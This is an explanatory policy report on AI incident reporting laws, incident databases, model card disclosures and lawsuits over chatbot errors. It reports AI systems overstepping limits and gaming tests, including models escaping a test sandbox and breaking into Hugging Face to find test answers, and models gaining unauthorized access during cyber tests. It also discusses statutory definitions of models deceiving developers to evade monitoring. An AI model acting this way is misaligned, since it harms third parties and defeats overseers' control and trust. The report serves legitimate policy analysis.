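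The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The FDA has the same rule for device makers.

Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information from these providers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. With this power, the Commission can investigate a worrying event before anyone decides whether it meets a definition, but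 it still depends heavily on the companies' answers. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, several civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about themselves.

### Four events in three states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on January 1, 2027. All three apply to developers of "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and they define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four events:

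1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

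A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

None of the four event definitions depends on whether the developer disclosed the behavior. A developer has to report a loss of control that kills someone even if it predicted exactly that in its system card. Three passages come closer to a test of what was known or expected, and they have different effects.

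The legislature defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, which makes disclosure a reason to report. If a developer's own system card described a danger, the developer can't easily argue that the resulting disaster was unforeseeable and therefore doesn't qualify.

The exclusion for evaluations depends on where the behavior occurred, not on whether the developer published it. Developers deliberately provoke deception to study it, and requiring them to report every success would flood the state with results that researchers had set out to produce. If a system card describes how a model tricked its monitor in a staged test, and the model then does the same during ordinary work at the company, the exclusion doesn't cover the later deception.

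"Materially increased" is the wording most likely to let developers report fewer incidents after disclosing a limitation, because the legislature didn't specify what the increase is measured against. Suppose a developer discloses that its model deceives the company's monitors in one of every 10,000 internal tasks, then finds another case consistent with that rate. The case shows no increase over the risk already published, but it might show one over the risk from a model that doesn't deceive its developer. The second baseline suits the law better, since one of the legislature's stated aims is to alert the government when dangerous capabilities emerge. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

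*An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also allows 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain" description. None asks whether the developer already knew of the behavior, although a regulator would learn a lot from the answer.

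As with the FDA's hidden stapler reports, the public won't see the individual reports, because all three states exempt them from their open-records laws. Each state will instead publish anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the totals won't name developers, customers won't be able to use them to tell whether a weakness that a developer disclosed has become more common.

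### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for the answers to the test.

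In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared this breach with the state definitions. The first three events require more harm than occurred, leaving only deception of the developer. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but it isn't clear whether they tried to hide this. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest requirement to meet would be materially increased catastrophic risk, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach in any of the three states.

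Whether the breach was behavior OpenAI wanted to see also depends on how specifically the evaluation is described. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, so under a broad description, the models did what it wanted. But it designed the test to elicit hacking of a prepared target, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, it hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. The same question arises for the four occasions on which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests.

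The developer writes the plan for its own evaluation, so its documents could matter here even though the law doesn't mention them. A plan "to elicit unsafe agent behavior" would cover almost anything a model did during the test, much as "may take unintended actions" covers almost anything a coding assistant does. A regulator could prevent this by borrowing the American drug rule and treating any behavior more specific or more severe than the plan describes as outside the plan.

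New York's legislature first passed a broader definition. According to Mondaq, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". That definition would have fit the Hugging Face breach much better, but the 2026 amendment replaced it with California's list before it took effect.

European law may be broader. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the breach reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be. They also note that OpenAI did inform the AI Office. However, MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports a dispute about an exemption for research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it isn't clear how it applies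 to a model that escapes from a test into the real world. The EU and the American states therefore have the same problem, since their exclusions for testing are based on the assumption that a test has no effects outside it.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Unexpected behavior would be a good candidate for reporting, while some types of event might matter less once people understand them thoroughly. Like a documentation-based definition, this approach could eventually exclude familiar failures. But a developer couldn't exempt a failure just by adding it to a system card, because regulators would decide which events to remove. The FDA also had that power when it exempted surgical staplers, so a regulator that stops collecting detailed reports of a familiar failure should at least keep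 publishing how often it happens.

### What developers must publish

The states' incident definitions give developers little reason to disclose a weakness, because disclosure seldom removes a reporting duty. But other parts of the same laws require developers to publish information and adhere to what they publish.

A "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must also follow the framework. Illinois delays this duty until 2028. Any frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report that states the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

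The report has to appear no later than the model, which addresses the problem of late model cards. This requirement helps much less with ordinary limitations, because the three states don't require developers to disclose how often a model invents legal citations or deletes files. A developer could comply fully with a report that details intended uses and catastrophic risks but omits all everyday failures.

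The states also prohibit "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. In California, each violation can cost up to $1 million. In New York, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer has a defense if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

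This prohibition makes it riskier to overstate a model's safety, but a developer can reduce that risk by saying less. "We use appropriate safeguards" is harder to prove false than "we block 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons". A vague statement could still be misleading if the developer knew that its safeguards usually failed, but a prosecutor would have to prove that it knew.

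The duty to follow the framework is a documentation-based test. A large developer breaks the law if it ignores its framework, even if nothing goes wrong, but not if it follows a weak one. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must still cover ten topics, including how the developer sets danger thresholds and manages risks from models it uses internally. California and Illinois require developers to describe how they "approach" these topics, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them, which gives its regulators a better basis for objecting to vague wording.

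### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A disagreement over the duty to follow a framework arose about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was its first launch of a model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's risk levels and safeguards. It added that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

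The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the group argued that under the framework, a model with high cybersecurity risk needs special safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

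OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the report it published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

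The two sides therefore disagreed about the rule as well as the facts:

| Reading of the framework | When the safeguards are necessary | Did the release comply without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | High cybersecurity risk | No |
| OpenAI | High cybersecurity risk together with long-range autonomy | Yes, if the model lacked long-range autonomy |

OpenAI's reading also adds a condition that outsiders can't easily check. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests while it developed better ones. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove its model lacked this ability, since an earlier, less advanced one already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A high score is some evidence against OpenAI, but it doesn't prove that a model can operate independently in the sense the framework intends.

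The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed to be claiming ambiguity "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it".

In OpenAI's defense, the dispute arose only because it classified the model as High as a precaution. If regulators punished a company for not meeting every requirement that follows from a cautious classification, the next company might wait for definitive evidence before classifying a model as dangerous. Safeguards against a model acting on its own also make more sense when the model can work alone for long periods, so OpenAI's reading isn't obviously a pretext.

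But a company that can explain an ambiguous promise after a release can choose the reading it has already met, which gives it much of the freedom of a vague limitation. OpenAI explained its framework in a system card, which raises the question of which document prevails. The DEF CON judges faced the same question with OLMo. Under SB 53, the answer could decide the case. If the explanation only restated what the framework had always meant, OpenAI complied, provided that the model lacked long-range autonomy. If it materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish a modified version with a justification, and it could still have been in breach on the day of the release.

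The good-faith defense would not settle this either. It protects a developer from penalties for false or misleading statements, such as a mistaken claim of compliance, but not for failing to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting a developer's unclear wording. It does direct courts to interpret the law itself "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which might favor the more protective reading.

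Only California's Attorney General can sue under these provisions, and the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation to Nolan. Ambiguity makes a suit less attractive because the state would first have to establish what the company had promised. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He described the requirements as adopting a safety plan of the company's choice, changing it when necessary, and not violating it or lying about it.

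From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to assess whether they have substantially complied. The auditor will see the documents without redactions. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions where necessary. An auditor who finds a safeguard rule ambiguous could recommend that the developer clarify it before the next release. This arrangement is close to the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues wanted, although the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

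The question about OpenAI's safeguards came up again within months, after the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for models it uses internally on a large scale.

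## How AI incident databases record known failures

In 2023, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against the airline Avianca, then filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. OpenAI had warned since ChatGPT's launch that it could give plausible but wrong answers. The AI Incident Database still recorded the brief as Incident 541, with 58 reports. Later that year, Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave his own attorney citations that Google's chatbot Bard had invented, and the attorney put them in a court motion. The database recorded this as Incident 623, with 12 reports.

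If an event didn't count as an incident when the developer had warned about it, the database would probably contain neither case. The harm was also too small for the AI incident laws to cover, so public databases are one of the few places where anyone can see how often a known failure like this one hurts people.

### How an event gets in

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether to include it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask five questions:

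- Is there a specific event?
- Can you identify an AI system?
- Did the system help cause the event?
- Did the event do harm, or come close to it?
- Is the evidence adequate?

None of these is about what the developer disclosed. To judge the system's role, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without it. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A company's disclosure can help show that an event took place, but no rule in the guide lets a disclosure disqualify an event.

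The language models that sort articles for the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor now use categories beyond incident, hazard and unrelated. An article can also be classified as "complementary information", such as an update on an earlier event, or as describing a beneficial use, according to the explanations the OECD publishes with the entries.

The third large collection is the AIAAIC repository, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes its definition, which covers a sudden event that becomes public and "takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". This includes more than harm, since a controversy can be a crisis for a company before anyone has shown that its system hurt people. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that the repository's editors, like those of the AI Incident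 Database, review public submissions and draw mainly on news and trade media.

| Collection | What qualifies | Who decides | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A specific event in which AI allegedly caused or nearly caused harm | Human editors | Record numbers up to 1618 at the end of July 2026 |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Harm from AI, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | Language models | About 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026 |
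| AIAAIC repository | A public disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Human editors | Hundreds of incidents in 2025 |

Like the OECD's definition, the other two make no exception for failures that the developer disclosed.

The AI Vulnerability Database collects weaknesses in AI systems rather than harmful events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) traces its inspiration to the CVE program, which gives each reported software vulnerability a number as a common reference. In a catalog of this kind, a developer's admission of a weakness is a reason to create an entry.

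### Incidents, issues and variants

Two years after the AI Incident Database opened, its editors had a backlog of reports that seemed important but described no harmful event. One described how researchers had fooled image recognition systems by slightly altering street signs. Nine covered facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, where no one had yet documented a Palestinian being misidentified. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second category, the issue, for such reports. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm event in which an AI system is implicated, and an issue as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected".

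A disclosed limitation is at most an issue under these definitions. For example, "This model invents legal citations" describes a risk. Under the current guide, that risk becomes an incident when an invented citation enters a "consequential legal workflow", such as a court filing or a decision that a client relies on. If a lawyer catches the citation in a private draft, editors normally treat it as an issue or an ordinary product error. The OECD could call the same draft a hazard, so the two collections would differ even if they received identical reports.

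McGregor, Paeth and Lam also expected language models to produce thousands of nearly identical incidents. They proposed the "variant", an incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as a known one. Editors would group variants under the first incident and give each a number such as 541.2, which would take much less work than writing a full record. In a blog post about the proposal, they added that large sets of variants could become safety tests, because they would show which inputs had led to harm.

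Editors have recorded similar cases of invented citations as separate incidents rather than as variants of one. In Incident 709, a person without a lawyer gave a court in Manchester one made-up case name and fictitious excerpts from three real cases, all from ChatGPT. The system, cause and harm closely resemble those of Incident 541, but the page for 541 lists no variants. The guide allows separate entries where grouping would hide differences in the people, places or official responses involved. It also advises against calling something a variant when the AI system is unknown, as it often is in court cases.

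Paeth and colleagues describe other cases that are hard to count. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against thousands of families. It isn't clear when that incident began or ended, or whether each family's ordeal should count as a separate incident. A recommendation algorithm may harm a society by spreading election falsehoods without measurably harming any one viewer. Editors also have to judge what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe.

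### From 129 court cases to 2,184

A specialized database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, gives a much better idea of how common invented citations are. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches AI and law at HEC Paris, started it. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by generative AI. Charlotin doesn't normally include a case based only on an opponent's accusation, although he makes a few exceptions.

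The count has risen quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in 12 countries in May 2025, and Derek Jones (2025) noted 212 on a mailing list for safety engineers that July. The latest figure comes from the software vendor Vaquill, which checked Charlotin's page on October 12, 2026.

| Date | Cases | Average added per day since the previous date |
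|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 | – |
| July 16, 2025 | 212 | Under 2 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 4 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5 |

About two-thirds of the cases are from the United States. These figures show when Charlotin added cases, not when people filed the false citations, and some of the growth may come from older decisions that readers sent him.

### What the count adds to a warning

A model card can state how often a model makes errors, but even a good one can't state how often users miss them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Lawyers presumably catch most of those errors. Charlotin's count is a minimum for the errors that lawyers and people representing themselves missed before filing.

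In five of Charlotin's entries from April to June 2023, three of the filers were representing themselves. The lawyers in the Avianca case said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. A warning to check every citation is least useful to people like these, who may have turned to a chatbot because they had no good legal database to check against. But money doesn't prevent citation errors. The AI Incident Database's recent additions include an emergency bankruptcy motion from Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American law firms, and a ruling in which an Indian tribunal reportedly relied on invented precedents.

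The page for Incident 541 lists the two lawyers and their client as the harmed parties, but false citations also harm others. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a ruling by New York judge Linda Kevins, who pointed out that false citations waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party. They may also damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote. None of these other people chose to use the chatbot, and they had no reason to read its warnings.

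It is harder to tell whether warnings work. The lawyer in the Avianca case told the court he was "unaware that its content could be false", so either he had not seen OpenAI's warning or it had made no impression on him. Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would teach other lawyers to be careful, but two years later he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). In 2026, a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse".

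The rising count doesn't prove that warnings have no effect, however. The number of cases that Charlotin adds in a given period is roughly

*C* = *N* × *r* × *d*

where *N* is the number of court filings that people prepare with AI, *r* is the share that contain invented material, and *d* is the share of those that a judge identifies and Charlotin finds. *C* was about three times as high in mid-2026 as in mid-2025. If *N* and *d* stayed the same, *r* tripled. But if four times as many filings involved AI and courts became twice as likely to catch the false ones, *r* fell by more than 60 percent. Both *N* and *d* have probably risen, because more lawyers use AI and more judges and opponents know what to look for, but nobody has measured either.

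The count therefore shows that warnings did not prevent thousands of false filings, but not how many they did prevent. The DEF CON judges knew less than this when they added a disclaimer about legal advice to OLMo's card.

### Old news, missing totals and overworked editors

Journalists have less reason to cover a failure once it is familiar. The Avianca brief drew 58 reports, while Cohen's motion drew 12, even though Cohen was far more famous than the lawyers in the earlier case. Two cases prove little, but they fit what one would expect. A database that depends on news can miss new cases of known failures, even without a rule excluding them. Charlotin's database is less prone to this because its main source is court decisions, and a judge has to rule on a motion whether or not its mistakes are newsworthy.

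News coverage distorts the record in other ways. The OECD's monitor, as Perset and colleagues described it in 2025, used reputable outlets selected by web traffic, which favors large ones. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to overrepresent rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports, and to underrepresent harms that occur inside private organizations or through routine administration.

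Editors' interests also affect what the database records. In *AI Incident Roundup*, a summary of the 148 records added from May through July 2026, Atherton (2026) explains that a large cluster came from Kosovo because reports of manipulated election videos had led him to search the local press and work backward. His search preserved events that the international press had mostly missed, but someone who looked only at the totals might conclude that Kosovo had a sudden wave of AI incidents. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, which would make the record less dependent on what journalists and editors happen to notice.

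Like the FDA's public device database, these collections don't record how often people use the products. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers against treating incident counts as safety rates. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates usage by combining numbers of users, the amount of text models process and spending on access to them. It compares this estimate with an index of incidents drawn from the AI Incident Database, company reports of misuse and lawsuits. Usage rose substantially faster than incidents, and the result held up under extensive checks.

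That is mildly reassuring, but the paper describes the incident index as "very noisy", partly because it mixes actual harms with near misses and attempts that companies blocked. Such a result might also be expected even if AI isn't becoming safer, because editors can process only so many reports. The AI Incident Database added 108 records from November 2025 through January 2026, according to Atherton's February roundup, and 148 from May through July. If harmful events had grown tenfold in between, its editors could hardly have kept up.

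Invented citations alone would overwhelm AI incident databases. Charlotin's 2,184 cases outnumber all the records that the AI Incident Database had created by the end of July. At 148 records every three months, its editors would need almost four years to enter his cases, even if they entered nothing else. At his recent pace, Charlotin adds about 450 cases every three months. From May through July, the AI Incident Database added 19 records in the group that covers errors in court filings, policy documents, journalism and other formal records.

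Paeth and colleagues see specialized databases as one answer, since their editors know the subject and can ignore other subjects. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that could also help by comparing each new report with existing incidents and suggesting the ones it may belong to. This would save editors some searching, but they would still have to decide whether a report describes the same event, a variant or something new.

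### Linking events to model cards

Researchers have compared incidents with model cards, but only by general type. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) searched about 460,000 cards on Hugging Face for sections about risk. They found 64,116, of which about 85 percent contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. From the rest they compiled 2,863 distinct risks and compared them with 869 events in the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among the incidents. The comparison doesn't show whether the developer of a model involved in a particular incident had disclosed the problem.

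To show whether a failure had already been disclosed, a database would need a field linking each event to the model version involved and the model card in force at the time. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) does something similar with companies' financial filings. For an incident, it finds the company's filing in force on that date, labels the event and the relevant passages by type of risk, and checks whether they match. It also looks at the company's next filing, which could show whether the company added the risk.

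A field for model cards would let researchers separate failures that the developer had disclosed with a rate, disclosed only vaguely, or not mentioned. All of these failures would stay in the database, whatever the card contained. If 500 court cases all matched the sentence "this model can make mistakes", that would be good evidence that the sentence was too broad to help anyone. If the developer replaced it with a specific warning about legal citations, researchers could compare the cases before and after, though they would need to know how many people used each version.

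No major AI incident database appears to have a field that links to the model card. The AI Incident Database has a field for the systems involved, where an editor might enter "ChatGPT" and "large language models". Atherton and McGregor caution that a product can change substantially under the same name, so a ChatGPT incident from 2023 and one from 2026 may involve very different models. Charlotin's database has a column for the AI tool, but three of the five entries from spring 2023 don't name a tool. FLARE-AI's form comes closest, but it links to the developer's policies instead of the model card.

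The OECD's common reporting framework of 2025 has part of what is needed. Perset and colleagues chose its 29 items from 88 candidates in four existing frameworks. One asks for the name and version of the AI system, but it is optional. The seven mandatory items are:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
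- type of harm

A reporter could attach a model card as supporting material, but the form doesn't ask for one. Perset and colleagues allow adopters of the framework to make more items mandatory. A government could therefore require the version and add a field for a link to the card while keeping its data comparable with other countries' data.

The lack of such a link already makes some entries hard to interpret. In August 2026, lawyers for the insurer State Farm apologized for citing cases that an AI research tool had invented. The automated explanation in OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Case Law Submitted in California Insurance Lawsuit* (2026) is that the tool "malfunctioned by hallucinating false case law". Whether the tool malfunctioned depends partly on whether the vendor had promised real citations or warned that some would be false. The monitor's language models don't check this.

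Filling in the field would often be difficult. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the date of a false citation is the day the lawyer filed it, but the lawyer may have used the chatbot weeks earlier, when a different version was running. Editors would also need archived copies of model cards, because developers revise them. Paeth and colleagues point out that even developers may not know exactly what happened, since customers can modify a system or connect it to others, and logs can be incomplete or lost. One of the database's classification schemes already marks each technical detail as either "known" or "potential", and editors could mark the model version in the same way.

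## When developers answer complaints by pointing to a warning

The AI Incident Database included the Avianca brief even though OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT can be wrong. Two years later, a similar warning helped OpenAI win a defamation suit. Other courts have been less persuaded when a company responded to a complaint by pointing to information the user could have read.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. The law firm Loeb & Loeb summarizes what followed in *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document, and ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet. After several more attempts, it produced a summary that falsely stated that the suit accused the radio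 host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl established within 90 minutes that this was wrong. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial.

The court gave three independent reasons, and the warnings contributed to two of them.

The court's first reason was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. The court considered a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated general warnings, including one directly below the text box. ChatGPT's replies had also included two limitations that applied to this request: it couldn't open the link, and its training data ended before the foundation sued. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", and he had a copy of the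 real complaint.

The second reason was that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make things up. The court replied that this reasoning would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he offered no evidence of that. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and the court counted OpenAI's warnings as further evidence of care.

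Finally, Walters admitted that the output had done him no damage. He would therefore have lost even if OpenAI had given no warning, so the case is weak evidence that a warning alone can defeat a claim.

The case is even weaker support for general warnings, because Riehl had so many other reasons to doubt ChatGPT's answer. A company considering sponsoring Walters's show might have asked ChatGPT about him without knowing about the lawsuit. It would have seen the warning below the text box but might well have believed the answer.

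Walters's lawyers objected to excusing falsehoods with disclaimers. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes their comparison of OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" The comparison is fair in one respect, because OpenAI addressed its warnings to users and Walters was not the user. A warning protects someone in his position only if it leads the reader to disbelieve the answer or check it, as Riehl did.

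In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman thinks little can be learned from such a poor case. But he notes that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, there is no point in bringing this type of suit. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, because a company that leads its industry largely sets its own standard.

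The same warning may also lose force over time. Tedone (2026), a lawyer who reviewed the case a year later, expects people to rely on AI more as it improves, regardless of disclaimers. If a chatbot answers 999 of 1,000 factual questions correctly, its users have much less reason to check an answer than if it gets 600 right. A person defamed by the one wrong answer is no better off, and may be worse off, because more people will believe it.

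### A correct page one click away

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against the airline even though it had published the right information. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which stated the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, and the airline refused.

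Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or "double-check information found in one part of its website on another part". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

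Riehl and Moffatt could both have checked the answers they received, but only Riehl had good reason to. Nothing in the reply from Air Canada's chatbot suggested that it was less reliable than the rest of the site. An AI developer that publishes a limitation on page 122 of a system card, but gives no sign of it in the product, is closer to Air Canada's position than to OpenAI's.

The decision mentions no warning that the chatbot could make mistakes, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether one would have helped Air Canada. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms, but failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy, so the decision leaves open whether those terms could have protected it.

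### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court rejected the argument that users know AI can be wrong. On May 28, 2026, the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making a series of false or unfounded claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). When people searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, an AI-generated summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. Google's AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and the article it cited first did not mention the publisher.

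Google argued that users could follow the links and check, and that they generally knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court was willing to accept that this might be true, but gave three reasons why it did not help Google:

- Someone who makes a false statement normally remains liable even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page.
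- The summary was complete and understandable on its own, and contained no indication that it might be unreliable. Users had no reason to check it.
- If everyone treated the summaries as unreliable and opened every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

The third reason applies to many AI products. A developer that markets a research assistant as a way to save time can't easily defend the assistant's errors by arguing that customers should have redone the research.

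The court was also concerned about what the publisher could do if Google were not responsible. The publisher couldn't sue the linked websites, because none of them had made the claims. Only the summary had connected the publisher to the other companies, and only Google could change how its AI produced summaries.

The contrast with Walters comes partly from what each plaintiff wanted. Walters sued for damages and had to prove OpenAI was at fault, so the company's warnings counted as evidence of care. The publisher wanted the statements to stop, and under German law it could get an injunction without proving fault. The statements were false and hurting the publisher's business no matter how careful Google had been.

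A general warning is also a poor answer to someone who has already reported a specific error, as the publisher had before it sued. It emailed Google, learned that the address could not process complaints, and submitted an online form. Three weeks after the first email, Google asked for more information. The court suggested that a duty to check a summary might begin only when somebody reports a problem, but Google had received such a report and had not compared the summary with its sources.

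Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcomed the ruling as the accountability that AI companies need. But the ruling is only an interim injunction, and Google announced that it would appeal, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The disputed summary carried no warning, so the case doesn't settle what effect a prominent one would have had. The court's first and third reasons suggest that the effect would have been small.

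### Berlin, Delaware and Hangzhou

Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of the same kind of product. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two decisions, explains that the Berlin judges did not treat AI summaries as the search company's own commercial statements. The judges thought users understand that the text summarizes other people's websites. This assumption had the same effect as a warning, but nobody had to show that users had read one. The two rulings don't directly conflict, because the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition rather than a damaged reputation.

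In a similar case in the United States, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false statements by its AI. The Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss in July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Google now has to defend the suit (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026), but it may still win. If the case goes further, an American court could have to assess AI warnings where the plaintiff hasn't conceded that he suffered no harm.

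The clearest account of what a good warning requires comes from a Chinese court case. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got the wrong address for a campus. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, and Liang, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, reports that the court dismissed the claim and that neither side appealed.

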